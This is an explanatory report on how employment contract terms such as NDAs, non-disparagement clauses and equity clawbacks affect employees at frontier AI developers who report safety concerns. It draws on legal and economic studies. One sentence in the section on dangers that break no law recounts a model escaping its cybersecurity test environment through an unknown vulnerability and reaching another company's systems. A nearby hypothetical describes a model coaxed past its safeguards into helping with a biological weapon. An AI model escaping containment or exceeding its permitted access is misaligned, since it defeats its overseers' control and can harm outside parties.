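# Employment contract terms and the internal reporting of safety concerns

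## What the contract terms are and where a safety concern can go

An employment contract sets an employee's pay, duties and notice period, and usually includes terms on what the employee may say, where legal disputes will go and what happens to shares when the job ends. Many employers also offer departing employees a second agreement with similar terms. Companies have ordinary reasons for these terms, such as protecting trade secrets, settling disputes cheaply and keeping people from leaving too soon. But the terms also apply to employees who have noticed misconduct or danger at work, and depending on the wording, they can make speaking up expensive or make it safer.

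The question matters at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon, and their staff see the results first. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for legislators, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue that employees can detect such risks far better than a regulator, because the technology moves fast and few outsiders understand it.

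A person with a safety concern can take it to three places. An internal report stays inside the company and goes to a manager, a hotline, a safety or compliance team, or the board. Escalation means taking the concern higher because the first recipient has not resolved it. An external report goes to a regulator, the police or a legislature. A public disclosure goes to the press, the public or an online forum. In everyday use, "whistleblower" mostly means someone who has gone to the authorities or the press, according to *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a study by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Someone who has only told her manager may not think of herself as a whistleblower, and under some laws she isn't one.

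### From hiring to exit

Ruth, a hypothetical employee, joins a frontier AI developer in California to test its models for dangerous abilities. Before her first day she gets a bundle of documents to sign.

One term is a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a promise not to reveal information the company treats as confidential. This information includes trade secrets, internal procedures and unreleased test results, so the NDA covers most of what Ruth could say about a dangerous model. The promise normally outlasts the job. A careful drafter adds a carve-out, a sentence stating which disclosures the contract does not restrict, such as reports to a government agency.

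Another is a mandatory arbitration clause. Ruth agrees, before any dispute exists, to bring claims against the company to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The clause doesn't limit what she may report, but if the company fires her for reporting and she wants to fight it, the case is heard out of public view. In principle, Ruth could refuse to sign and look for another job. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, an explainer from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that very few people seriously consider that while filling out hiring paperwork.

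Part of Ruth's pay is equity, in the form of shares, options or similar units. It vests, meaning she earns it in instalments, often over about four years. The part she has already earned is her vested equity. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median total pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. That works out at roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year in equity.

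Forfeiture is the loss of pay or equity that the company has not yet paid out. If Ruth leaves or loses her job halfway through the vesting schedule, she normally forfeits the unvested part. A clawback lets the employer take back pay or equity she has already earned or received. Even without a clawback, vested shares in a private company are hard to turn into money. Employees often have to wait for a tender offer, when the company lets them sell. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that control over those sales gives the company enormous leverage over its staff.

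After three years Ruth resigns, and the company sends her an exit agreement that offers some severance pay. The agreement contains a release of claims, in which she gives up the right to sue the company over what happened while she worked there. If a manager demoted her for raising a concern, she may give up that claim too, to the extent the law allows. The agreement also contains a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the employer, even with true or public information. Some companies put this clause in the hiring contract as well. GAO uses "NDA" for both non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements. A non-disclosure agreement would still let Ruth say that she thinks the company is careless, provided she revealed nothing confidential, but the non-disparagement clause would forbid this even if she were citing a newspaper article.

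A departing employee who refuses to sign usually loses only the severance. Some employers have made refusal riskier. Until 2024, for example, OpenAI required departing staff to sign to keep their vested equity. Working out what the documents forbid takes a lawyer, and two of the specialists GAO interviewed said the cost of legal advice deters people from reporting.

### Which term touches which destination

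The table shows what each term does on its face, before anyone asks whether a court would enforce it.

| Term | Internal report | External report | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDA | No limit, unless the company also restricts sharing between teams | Limits it on paper, unless a carve-out or a statute overrides the promise | Forbids it where the information is confidential |
| Non-disparagement clause | No limit | Broad wording may seem to forbid it | Forbids criticism, true or false |
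| Mandatory arbitration clause | No limit, but a later claim over retaliation goes to a private arbitrator | Same | Same |
| Release of claims | No limit, but the employee gives up claims over past retaliation | Same | Same |
| Vesting and forfeiture | No limit, but dismissal costs the unvested equity | Same | Same |
| Clawback | No limit, but earned pay is at risk if the term lets the company act after a dismissal | Earned pay is at risk if the company treats the report as a breach | Earned pay is at risk if the disclosure breaks another promise |

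Almost none of the terms in the first column prohibit Ruth from raising a concern with her manager. A non-disparagement clause, the term that has drawn the most anger in AI, does not, as written, cover internal reports. Any effect on internal reporting therefore has to be indirect. She might fear that an awkward report will lead to dismissal and the loss of her unvested shares. She might think that a manager who knows she can't go elsewhere has less reason to listen. Or she might misread the contract and keep quiet to be safe.

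A chilling effect is silence caused by fear of a contract term, whether or not a court would enforce it. Most of the specialists GAO consulted said that unclear or overly restrictive NDAs deter people from coming forward. Some explained that this can happen even when the agreement has no legal force, because employees don't know that. This account is plausible and comes from people who see such cases, but they represent only six organisations that advise would-be reporters or employers, and they gave no count of how often it happens. GAO was also studying external reports to federal agencies rather than internal ones.

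### Most people seem to start inside

The first column matters more if more people use it. Participants in the AI debate often say that three-quarters of the people who win awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, had first tried to raise the problem inside their organisations. The SEC pays these awards, worth 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects, when a tip leads to sanctions of more than $1 million.

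The figure comes from the *OWB 2021 Annual Report* (2022) by the SEC's Office of the Whistleblower, where the wording is narrower. About 60 percent of that year's recipients were current or former insiders of the organisation they reported. More than 75 percent of those insiders had raised their concerns with a supervisor, with compliance staff or through an internal reporting system, or "understood" that a supervisor or compliance staff already knew. This group is a little under half of all recipients, and it includes some people who may never have made an internal report. GAO lists 116 recipients for that year, which would make about 70 insiders.

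*Going Dark(er)* (Platt, 2023) collects the figures for earlier years, which ran between about 80 and 85 percent from fiscal year 2014 to 2020, slightly above the 2021 number. In 2014 and 2020 the SEC counted only people who had raised the matter, and the share was still above 80 percent, so the looser wording of the other years probably doesn't inflate the result much. The SEC dropped the statistic from its report for 2022 without explanation. One of Platt's guesses is that the agency found its records unreliable, which would make the older figures doubtful too.

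A bigger problem with relying on this figure is that award recipients are a small and unusual group. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records awards to 48 people in a year that brought in about 27,000 tips, though some 12,000 of those tips came from two individuals. (Awards come long after tips, so these aren't the same people, but the numbers give a rough idea of how few tipsters receive one.) The group leaves out employees who had no reason to write to the SEC because their manager fixed the problem, those who got no answer and gave up, and those who never spoke up. Internal reporting can also raise the size of an award, which gives claimants a reason to try it and to mention that they did. The figure supports the conclusion that insiders who eventually make a successful external report have usually reported internally first, but it can't show how many of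 the people who notice a problem tell anyone.

Fraud cases show a similar pattern. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, draws on cases that its examiners investigated. Tips exposed 43 percent of the frauds, and employees supplied 55 percent of the tips. When people took a tip directly to someone instead of using a formal channel such as a hotline, they most often went first to a direct supervisor (32 percent). This sample, too, overrepresents successful reports, because it includes only frauds that were caught. Fraud is also a crime that involves a victim and a sum of money, which may not be true of an unsafe AI model.

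Still, both sources suggest that the first warning about a problem will often be a conversation with a boss, and American law can leave people unprotected at that point. The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that created the award programme, protects employees from retaliation, which means dismissal, demotion or other harm done to someone because they reported. In *Digital Realty* (2018), the Supreme Court held that an employee must have reported to the SEC to get that protection. An employee who went only to her supervisor would therefore have no claim under Dodd-Frank, though other statutes do cover internal reports.

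### Dangers that break no law

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that someone has broken the law, so they may not protect an employee who reports a dangerous AI model if no law has been broken.

For Ruth, the main statute is section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code. It is strong by American standards because it protects employees who report a violation of any law or regulation, whether to the government or inside the company. LawAI gives an example of its limits. Suppose internal tests show that a model, with a little coaxing past its safeguards, gives extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company releases it anyway. An employee who worked on the tests tells the government, and the company fires her. Section 1102.5 does not protect her unless the release violated some law or regulation. California has since passed an AI-specific statute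 that covers some of the gravest risks.

Sayidali and colleagues cite a real incident in which an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They write that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee if they had seen the danger beforehand and warned a government body.

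No general federal statute protects private-sector employees who report wrongdoing; Congress has legislated industry by industry, for railways, food companies and others. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains that employees of listed companies with AI products may have protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate fraud, but only if the disclosure concerns securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of SEC rules. A concern that a model could help make a weapon doesn't obviously fit. Some laws are broader. Federal employees can report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety without naming a broken law. A few states, including New York and Illinois, have similar language for private employers, but most frontier developers have their headquarters in California.

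Trade secret law has the same gap. Since 2016, a federal statute has given people immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If Ruth takes confidential test results to a regulator because the model frightens her, and nobody has broken a law, the immunity doesn't cover her. Her NDA then has fewer exceptions than it would if her employer were committing accounting fraud.

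Ruth's job description may also hurt her. The company pays her to find dangers, so her warnings are part of her ordinary work, which lawyers call duty speech. Ganz and Koch warn that states protect duty speech inconsistently, so an employer could argue that a safety tester who raised an alarm was only doing her job and made no protected report. This problem directly affects internal reports and the people most likely to make them.

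Some of these limits have decent reasons behind them. LawAI notes that if the law protected every disclosure about an AI model, a company could steal a rival's secrets by hiring the right employee, and publishing the details of a dangerous ability could help people who want to use it. Even Ganz and Koch, who want much stronger protection, don't recommend extending it to public disclosure in the United States, where they say that would have no precedent. But where no statute applies, an employee concerned about a danger that breaks no law has to rely on the wording of her contract and on what her company's policies promise.

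### What researchers can measure

Research on how these terms affect reporting includes economists' and legal scholars' theories about how people decide whether to speak, comparisons of reporting before and after a change in the law, studies of archived cases, and experiments. Other evidence comes from regulators' enforcement files on companies that wrote silencing terms into their contracts, public inquiries and staff surveys in healthcare, and documents the AI developers have published.

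Few of these sources count internal reports. Agencies keep records of the external reports they receive, and newspapers keep archives, but an internal report may leave no record outside the company, and a spoken one may leave no record at all. This makes even a clear result hard to interpret. If complaints to a regulator fall after a company tightens its contracts, staff may have stopped raising concerns, or they may have taken them to managers who dealt with them.

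## How a contract term changes the decision to report

An employee who has noticed a problem can weigh what a report might achieve against what it might cost her. A simple inequality is enough to show where a contract comes in. She reports if

p × b > c + q × E

On the left, p is the chance that the report changes anything, and b is what that change would be worth to her in money. On the right, c is the expected cost of retaliation, including lost salary and unvested shares, minus what she could expect to recover through the law. Her estimate of the chance of losing her vested equity is q, and the value of that equity is E.

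Few people make this calculation before reporting a concern to a manager. People also speak up out of loyalty or duty, and the model has to include those motives in b. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on work by the legal scholar Orly Lobel, who lists several influences on whistleblowing, including confidence that the organisation will deal with the wrongdoing (part of p), the seriousness of the allegation and the availability of a reward (both part of b). On this account, material incentives matter more when the misconduct looks minor and people have little inner motive to report it. If that is right, a contract term that makes reporting costly is more likely to deter someone with a vague worry than someone who is sure that people will get hurt.

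Colleagues can also affect the decision to report. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026) models whistleblowing in Britain's National Health Service with similar payoffs, except that the person who reports is punished only if the organisation rejects the report. A higher p therefore makes the benefit more likely and the punishment less likely. In the same model, colleagues decide whether to back the person who reports. Witnesses who do so expose their own conduct to scrutiny, even if the report succeeds. So a contract term that frightens Ruth's colleagues out of backing her could lower her p, even if the term doesn't worry her.

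The table shows which symbol each term moves.

| Term | What it changes |
|---|---|
| NDA | Raises c for external reports and public disclosures, because the company could sue; does little to internal reports |
| Non-disparagement clause | Raises c for public criticism, and raises q if a breach can cost vested equity |
| Mandatory arbitration clause | Raises c if employees expect to recover less from an arbitrator than from a court |
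| Release of claims | Raises c for anyone who expects to sign one, because it gives up the legal remedy |
| Forfeiture of unvested equity | Raises c, because dismissal stops the vesting |
| Clawback | Raises q |
| Carve-out | Lowers c and q for the disclosures it lists |
| Promise not to retaliate | Lowers c if employees believe it |

None of these terms directly raises p, which depends mostly on who receives the report and whether they have the power to act on it.

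### An example with $2 million at stake

As an illustration, suppose Ruth has $2 million in vested equity and her contract contains a clawback. She thinks there is a 5 percent chance that she would lose the shares if she reported, so her expected loss is $100,000. She also sees a 30 percent chance that the report will change something, values that change at $500,000, and puts the expected cost of retaliation at $60,000.

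The left side of the inequality is $150,000. Without the clawback, the right side is $60,000, so Ruth reports. The clawback raises the right side to $160,000, so she keeps quiet, even though the company hasn't threatened her or taken back anyone's shares.

Now the company promises never to use the clause but leaves it in the contract. Ruth believes the managers who made the promise, but they could leave, or a new owner could decide to use the clause, so she lowers q to 2 percent rather than zero. A senior colleague has $6 million in vested equity and otherwise makes the same estimates as Ruth.

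| | q | Ruth's total cost | Her colleague's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause in force | 5% | $160,000: silent | $360,000: silent |
| Promise made, clause kept | 2% | $100,000: reports | $180,000: silent |
| Clause deleted | 0% | $60,000: reports | $60,000: reports |

The promise is enough for Ruth but not for her colleague, who probably knows more and whose warning might carry more weight. Deleting the clause works for both of them because it sets q to zero, so E no longer matters. In practice, deletion has this effect only if it also covers people who signed the old version and the company has no other hold over the shares, such as control of tender offers.

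The example may overstate the effect on internal reports. Since a non-disparagement clause doesn't cover them, Ruth could lose vested shares only through a longer chain of events, such as a dismissal followed by a dispute over her exit agreement. If she puts the chance of that at 1 percent, the expected loss is $20,000 and she speaks up.

But expected values understate how much people dislike risking most of what they own. If Ruth's total wealth is $2.2 million, including the shares, and each doubling of wealth is worth the same to her (economists call this logarithmic utility), she would give up about $250,000 to avoid a 5 percent chance of losing $2 million.

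### Two views of the outside routes

So far, p has been fixed in the model. But a manager may respond differently to an internal report depending on whether the employee could take the matter elsewhere, and people disagree about what follows from this.

One argument is that internal and external reporting are substitutes. An employee who can't go to a regulator or a newspaper will take her concern to the company, which knows the system best and can fix it fastest. If so, closing the external routes should increase internal reporting, and opening those routes or paying people to use them should reduce it. Companies have a legitimate interest in hearing of a problem before the authorities do.

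The opposing argument is that closing the outside routes takes away employees' leverage, which reduces internal reports and makes managers slower to act on those that remain. Suppose that fixing Ruth's problem would delay a launch at a cost of $10 million, while exposure after an ignored warning would cost $100 million. A manager who looks only at the money will act if she puts the chance of exposure above 10 percent, so an NDA that lowers her estimate from 15 to 5 percent changes her decision. Once Ruth senses this, her own p might drop from 30 to 10 percent. The left side of Ruth's inequality is then only $50,000, less than the $60,000 she expects retaliation to cost, so she says nothing even if the company has deleted the clawback.

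In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving a failing organisation "exit" and complaining to it "voice". When exit is easy, the people who would have complained may leave instead, but complaints carry more force when the people making them could leave. Reporting to a regulator can put similar pressure on a manager, though it isn't quite exit because the employee may stay in her job.

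Some evidence comes from lawsuits under the False Claims Act, a US law that lets private citizens sue companies for defrauding the government and keep part of the money. Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) found that only half of the whistleblowers in these lawsuits had reported internally before contacting regulators. That is well below the share among SEC award recipients and is consistent with the concern that rewards lead employees to bypass internal reporting. However, whistleblowers were less likely to report internally when the company's governance was weaker, and those companies were also less likely to investigate internally and more likely to retaliate. Employees who bypassed internal reporting may have been right to expect a poor response. The lawsuits don't show how many of them would have gone to a manager if the law hadn't existed, so it remains unclear whether rewards discourage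 internal reporting.

Lobel's position falls between the two. She would have employees report internally first, but considers it reasonable for them to go outside if the company doesn't respond. This keeps the leverage as long as the contract allows outside reporting. The state laws that narrowed NDAs offer a more direct test, but Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, in *Nondisclosure agreements and externalities from silence*, measured their effect on online employer reviews, which are public disclosures rather than internal reports.

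### When losing the job costs more

Economists have tested the retaliation part of the model by studying how reporting changes when dismissal does workers more or less harm. Nearly all of these studies count external reports.

Dahl and Knepper (2022), in *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, studied complaints to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces discrimination law. Each year, at least 1 in 28 American workers reports harassment in anonymous surveys, while about 1 in 11,000 files a formal complaint. Unfiled complaints can't be counted, so Dahl and Knepper examined the quality of the filed ones. When reporting becomes riskier, workers with weaker cases should be the first to stop filing, and the share of complaints with merit should rise. They counted a complaint as having merit if the company settled, if the worker withdrew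 it in return for benefits, or if the agency found reasonable cause.

In July 2013 North Carolina cut the most a worker could collect in state unemployment insurance from about $14,000 to $7,000, which made dismissal more costly for workers. The state made the cut because its insurance fund was short of money, for reasons unrelated to harassment. Dahl and Knepper used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in North Carolina with the change in other southern states over the same period. They estimated that the share of harassment complaints with merit rose by 6.7 percentage points, from a base of 21.1 percent. This estimate is from the version published in the *American Economic Review* in 2026 and is based on 9,953 complaints. Smaller cuts in six other states were followed by a smaller rise.

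They also analyzed about 195,000 complaints filed from 1995 to 2016 and found that a rise of one percentage point in local unemployment increased the share with merit by less than 0.1 percentage points.

The North Carolina result is persuasive about the direction of the effect, but less so about its size. The number of complaints didn't fall detectably. Dahl and Knepper attribute this to employers tolerating worse harassment when they expect workers to keep quiet, so that new and more serious complaints replace the ones workers no longer file. They acknowledge that they can't separate this from the change in workers' willingness to report. In their 2022 draft, they estimated that the cut had deterred about 307 complaints, compared with the 778 that workers filed. That estimate leaves out the possibility that harassment itself got worse, so it may be too high.

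In the published version of the study's model, a worker first decides whether to complain inside the company, and then whether to file with the EEOC. Being able to file later makes the internal complaint more attractive. This supports the leverage argument in the dispute over outside routes in theory, but the data cover only the decision to file with the EEOC.

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) ran the opposite test, using large increases in unemployment benefits. After these increases, more workers complained to the regulator about safety at their workplaces. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the extra complaints were valid. The effect was concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely, judging by their weak employee relations, internal controls and monitoring. A good relationship with management seems to protect workers and make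 unemployment benefits matter less to their decision to report.

Legal protection should also lower c, if the remedy is adequate. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, examined American states whose courts had begun to forbid employers to fire workers for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation after an injury. Workplace injuries fell substantially, and the new protection accounts for 14 percent of the decline in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994. Statutes against retaliatory firing helped only where employers faced strong enough penalties. The study measured injuries rather than reports, so some of the gain may have come from workers who raised hazards with a supervisor, and some from injured workers who could now claim compensation safely.

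Appeals court decisions have sometimes raised b, on the other side of the inequality, by increasing the money available to whistleblowers under the False Claims Act. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, found that more people then sued. The government also joined a larger share of the lawsuits, so the increase did not come mainly from worthless cases.

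None of these workers had finances like Ruth's. A $7,000 cut in unemployment benefits means little to an engineer who earns half a million dollars a year and could probably find another job within weeks. Dahl and Knepper split their unemployment results by industry wage and got similar estimates for better-paid and worse-paid industries, but neither estimate was precise enough to rule out zero. The studies support the claim that people report less when reporting puts more of their income at risk. They don't show how much less people would report with $2 million at risk, a question that studies of employee stock options come closer to addressing.

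### Obeying clauses that no court would enforce

Since q is a belief, a clause can raise it even if it is unenforceable. The best evidence comes from studies of non-compete clauses, in which employees promise not to join a competitor after they leave. Some American states refuse to enforce these clauses. The studies measure job changes rather than reporting, but they show how people respond to a contract term that has no legal force.

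Using survey data on 11,500 people in the US labour force, Starr, Prescott and Bishara found in *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (2020) that workers with non-competes changed jobs less often, and that those who moved were more likely to avoid competitors. This was true both in states that enforce the clauses and in states that don't. Workers who sign non-competes may differ from those who don't, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that the clauses caused these differences.

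Ignorance of the law explains part of this effect. Prescott and Starr (2024) found in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability* that employees tend to believe even clearly unenforceable non-competes are enforceable. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, about 70 percent of employees in states that don't enforce the clauses wrongly thought they were enforceable, compared with about 75 percent who correctly thought so in states that do. People seem to assume that a contract is enforceable as written, wherever they live. Those who were mistaken probably passed up better jobs as a result.

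Prescott and Starr then told some employees what the law was. The information changed their beliefs and what they said they would do, but the clause still affected their decision about a new job. Perhaps they feared being sued, even though they would win, or felt obliged to do what they had agreed to. In Ruth's case, a memo saying that a clause is void would probably lower q, but not to zero, much like the promise never to use the clause.

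*Clause and Effect*, a field experiment by Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr, gives stronger causal evidence because the researchers assigned the clauses at random. In about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters at two finance firms, they varied whether the contract contained a non-compete, how prominent it was and how long it lasted. Removing the non-compete increased movement between competing employers by 36 to 52 percent but didn't cause secrets to leak, and the researchers could rule out even small effects on leaks. All the contracts also contained an NDA, so a company that drops a non-compete can still use an NDA to protect its confidential information.

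Many of the recruiters seemed unaware of the non-compete until the firm contacted them after the job ended. Similarly, an employee who has never noticed a clawback clause behaves as if q were zero, so the clause can't deter her from raising a concern with her manager. The clause starts to affect her decision when a colleague leaves, receives a warning letter and tells coworkers about it.

In the policy memo *Supporting Fair Competition by Reining in Non-Disclosure Agreements*, Arnow-Richman, Carlson and colleagues (2022) cite estimates that an NDA or similar term binds 33 to 57 percent of American workers, and 73 percent of those in computer or mathematical jobs. They note that some employers put unlawful non-competes in their contracts and count on workers not knowing the law and fearing a lawsuit, and they suspect that employers use NDAs in the same way. This would cost employers little,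 because they would not have to show that a clause is valid unless they went to court.

### What hotline records can show

The one large study that counts internal reports directly is an accounting paper, *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020). It uses nearly two million reports that employees at more than 1,000 listed US companies made through internal hotlines and web forms. Companies whose employees used the system more went on to face fewer government fines and serious lawsuits. NAVEX runs the hotlines and supplied the data, so it has an obvious interest in the result. Its sales document, NAVEX (2022), gives the difference in lawsuits as 6.9 percent over three years, based on a 2018 draft of the study.

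In a NAVEX Global press release (2019), Welch interprets a high number of reports as a sign of a healthier workplace, where managers hear about problems before they become expensive. A company might also get many reports because it has many problems. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* describes this ambiguity and credits the study with resolving some of it. The companies with the most reports had fewer lawsuits later, when they should have had more if reports mainly reflected misconduct.

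A harder objection is that reporting volume may reflect other qualities of a firm. A company with decent managers and a competent legal department will probably get more reports, because employees expect an answer (a high p) and don't fear for their jobs (a low c). The same company will probably break fewer laws and settle disputes earlier, whether or not anyone calls the hotline. Stubben and Welch couldn't assign hotlines or reporting habits at random, so a company that persuaded its staff to report more might see its lawsuits fall by less than 6.9 percent or not fall at all. They also didn't compare companies by employment contract terms, so we don't know whether those terms were related to how often people reported.

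## What happened when US states narrowed non-disclosure agreements

After the #MeToo movement showed how non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) had helped to hide sexual harassment, California, New Jersey and Illinois stopped employers from using them to conceal certain kinds of misconduct. The laws took effect in 2019 and 2020. To test whether such agreements keep people quiet, researchers would like many employers to lose them at once, for reasons unrelated to how much their own staff complain, and these laws came close to that. Several groups of economists and accounting scholars have since studied the results, but nearly everything they measured is a public disclosure or an external report.

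### What the laws barred

*Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) quotes and compares the state laws, of which California's SB 1300 is the broadest. Under SB 1300, employers may not make people sign away the right to disclose "unlawful or potentially unlawful conduct" at work, either as a condition of employment or in exchange for a raise or bonus. The law explicitly covers non-disparagement agreements and applies to agreements signed before it took effect.

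| Law | In force | Agreements it covers | What employees may disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1300 | January 2019 | Those required for a job, raise or bonus | Any unlawful or potentially unlawful act at work |
| California SB 820 | January 2019 | Settlements | Sexual assault, sexual harassment, sex discrimination |
| New Jersey S121 | March 2019 | Employment contracts and settlements | Discrimination, retaliation, harassment |
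| Illinois Workplace Transparency Act | January 2020 | Employment terms the employee could not negotiate | Discrimination, retaliation, harassment |
| California SB 331 | January 2022 | Settlements and severance agreements | Any harassment or discrimination (settlements); any unlawful conduct (severance) |
| Speak Out Act (federal) | December 2022 | Agreements signed before a dispute | Sexual harassment and sexual assault |

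The 2019 and 2020 laws still let employers protect trade secrets, and New Jersey also lets them protect business plans and customer information. Suppose Ruth wants to publish test results showing that an unreleased model gives good advice on making a weapon. SB 1300 wouldn't help her, because the results are probably a trade secret and the company may have broken no law. The law would help her if she wanted to write about a manager who harassed her colleagues. Under SB 331, the company can't use severance pay in her exit agreement to buy her silence about unlawful conduct. The Speak Out Act applies nationwide but wouldn't help her disclose a concern about a dangerous model.

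The Deborah L. Rhode Center on the Legal Profession (2026), at Stanford, studied SB 820, also known as the STAND Act, and found that it hadn't caused the dramatic harms its critics predicted. Settlement amounts don't seem to have dropped, which is one worry about laws that stop employers from buying victims' silence. Survivors of harassment and assault who had signed older agreements described isolation, difficulty finding jobs and fear that someone would enforce the agreement against them.

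### Comparing industries as well as states

Sockin and colleagues published the main study of the three states' laws in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in 2026. Their working paper, *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (2022), explains the method in more detail. They used reviews from Glassdoor, a website where current and former employees anonymously rate their employers from one to five stars, describe the job's pros and cons, and can add advice for management. The working paper covers about 3.9 million reviews from January 2015 to June 2021.

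Because the reviews are anonymous, NDAs should matter less here than in a newspaper interview. But anonymity doesn't fully protect reviewers. More than 100 employers have sued Glassdoor to find out who wrote a review, although most lost.

In a simple difference-in-differences, if ratings fell by 0.10 stars in California and by 0.06 stars in states without such a law, the estimated effect would be a fall of 0.04 stars. This estimate is correct only if ratings in both groups would have moved in parallel without the law. Using this method, Sockin and colleagues estimated a fall of 0.044 stars, or 1.2 percent, in industries where NDAs are common.

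The same states passed other workplace measures at about the same time, including harassment training and limits on forced arbitration. If these improved workplaces, they would have raised ratings and hidden part of the effect of the NDA laws. The researchers therefore also compared industries. Narrowing NDAs should change more reviews in industries where more workers have signed one, whereas harassment training should affect industries about equally. In a survey of 33,000 workers, the share with an NDA ranged from 41 percent in construction to 70 percent in professional, scientific and technical services.

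In this triple comparison, ratings fall by 0.27 stars as NDA coverage goes from no workers to all workers. About 60 percent of workers have an NDA, so the average effect is 0.27 × 0.6, or 0.16 stars. That is 4.7 percent of the average rating of 3.48. Before the laws took effect, ratings had moved roughly in parallel.

No industry has NDA coverage near zero, though, so the calculation extends a straight line well beyond the data, and the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The observed difference between construction and professional services implies an effect of about 0.08 stars.

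### More complaints, less hiding

For most outcomes, the estimates in the PNAS article are slightly larger than those in the working paper. The newer figures come from *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), a summary by the Upjohn Institute, where Sojourner works.

| Public disclosure on Glassdoor | 2022 working paper | 2026 article |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | down 5% | down 6% |
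| Mentions of harassment | up 22% | up 24% |
| Length of "Cons" text | up 8% | up 8% |
| Length of "Pros" text | no clear change | no change |
| Advice to management | up 3% | up 6% |
| Hiding one's identity | down 23% (job titles, in negative reviews) | down |

The 22 percent rise in reviews containing words such as "bully", "hostile" or "harass" looks large because only 1.9 percent of reviews contained them before. It amounts to about four more reviews in every thousand. The shift in ratings was broader, with one-star reviews rising by 16 percent and five-star reviews falling by 14.5 percent in the working paper. According to the Upjohn Institute, firms that already had low ratings account for most of the drop in the average rating, and the gap between better and worse employers widened.

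The fall in concealment is the best evidence that fear had kept people quiet. Glassdoor reviewers can leave out their job title, and about 16 percent of those who gave three stars or fewer did so. Workers who had merely become unhappier would have no obvious reason to take fewer precautions. Glassdoor also changed its review form around the time California's law took effect. That change reduced concealment too, but by similar amounts in the industries and states the researchers were comparing.

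Sockin and colleagues can't say whether non-disclosure or non-disparagement clauses did more to silence people, because employers often combine the two and the data don't separate them. This matters for Ruth because a company could drop its non-disparagement clause and keep a broad definition of confidential information.

### Other explanations for the fall in ratings

The most obvious alternative explanation is #MeToo, which might have made people more willing to criticise their employers whatever their contracts said. Sockin and colleagues looked at ratings after newspapers exposed the film producer Harvey Weinstein in October 2017, more than a year before the first law. Ratings in NDA-heavy industries in the three states fell within three months, but the effect had mostly faded after a year, which makes a lasting change in attitudes less likely. They also compared the three states only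 with states that had passed narrower harassment laws and had presumably gone through a similar public debate. The estimated fall in ratings was then about 30 percent smaller and only weakly significant, and the fall in concealment was no longer statistically significant. Some of the original estimate may therefore reflect the politics of the period, although the narrower laws may also have had some effect of their own.

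Three states are also a small sample, however many people wrote reviews in them. The researchers picked three states at random, treated them as if they had passed the laws, and repeated this 500 times. About 5 percent of these simulated reforms showed a larger fall in ratings than the real one. This is reasonable evidence of an effect, but weaker than one might expect from millions of reviews.

California also accounts for most of the result. Taken separately, its law had nearly three times the effect of Illinois's, and New Jersey's had no detectable effect. Sockin and colleagues consider this plausible because they classify California's law as the broadest and New Jersey's as the narrowest. The pattern fits less well with the ranking by Holstead and colleagues, who place Illinois below New Jersey because employers in Illinois may keep a restriction if they have negotiated it with the employee.

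Minimum wage increases could also have distorted the comparison, because all three states raised theirs around the time of the reforms. If the increases pleased restaurant workers, whose industry uses relatively few NDAs, ratings in finance would look worse by comparison. Ratings in industries with few NDAs did seem to rise after the laws. But the estimate barely changed when the researchers adjusted for local earnings, so minimum wages are probably not the explanation.

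The laws also strengthened protection against retaliation for workers who spoke out, and the effect of this change is harder to separate from that of narrowing NDAs. The triple comparison removes any benefit that was equal across industries. But if the protection mattered more to people who had signed an NDA, the estimate includes both effects. A company that deleted an NDA clause without offering credible protection against retaliation might therefore see a smaller change.

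The laws freed employees to discuss unlawful conduct, but ratings also fell for pay and benefits, career opportunities and work-life balance, even though poor promotion prospects, for example, are rarely illegal. Employers may have deleted whole clauses instead of adding an exception, or workers who heard about the laws may have thought they could now say anything. Either way, a narrow change in the law would have made people much freer to talk, which is the opposite of workers obeying a clause that no court would enforce. Something unrelated may also have made workers in these industries unhappier, in which case the estimates are too high. The researchers couldn't see the contracts, so they can't tell which explanation is right.

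### Publicity may have done some of the work

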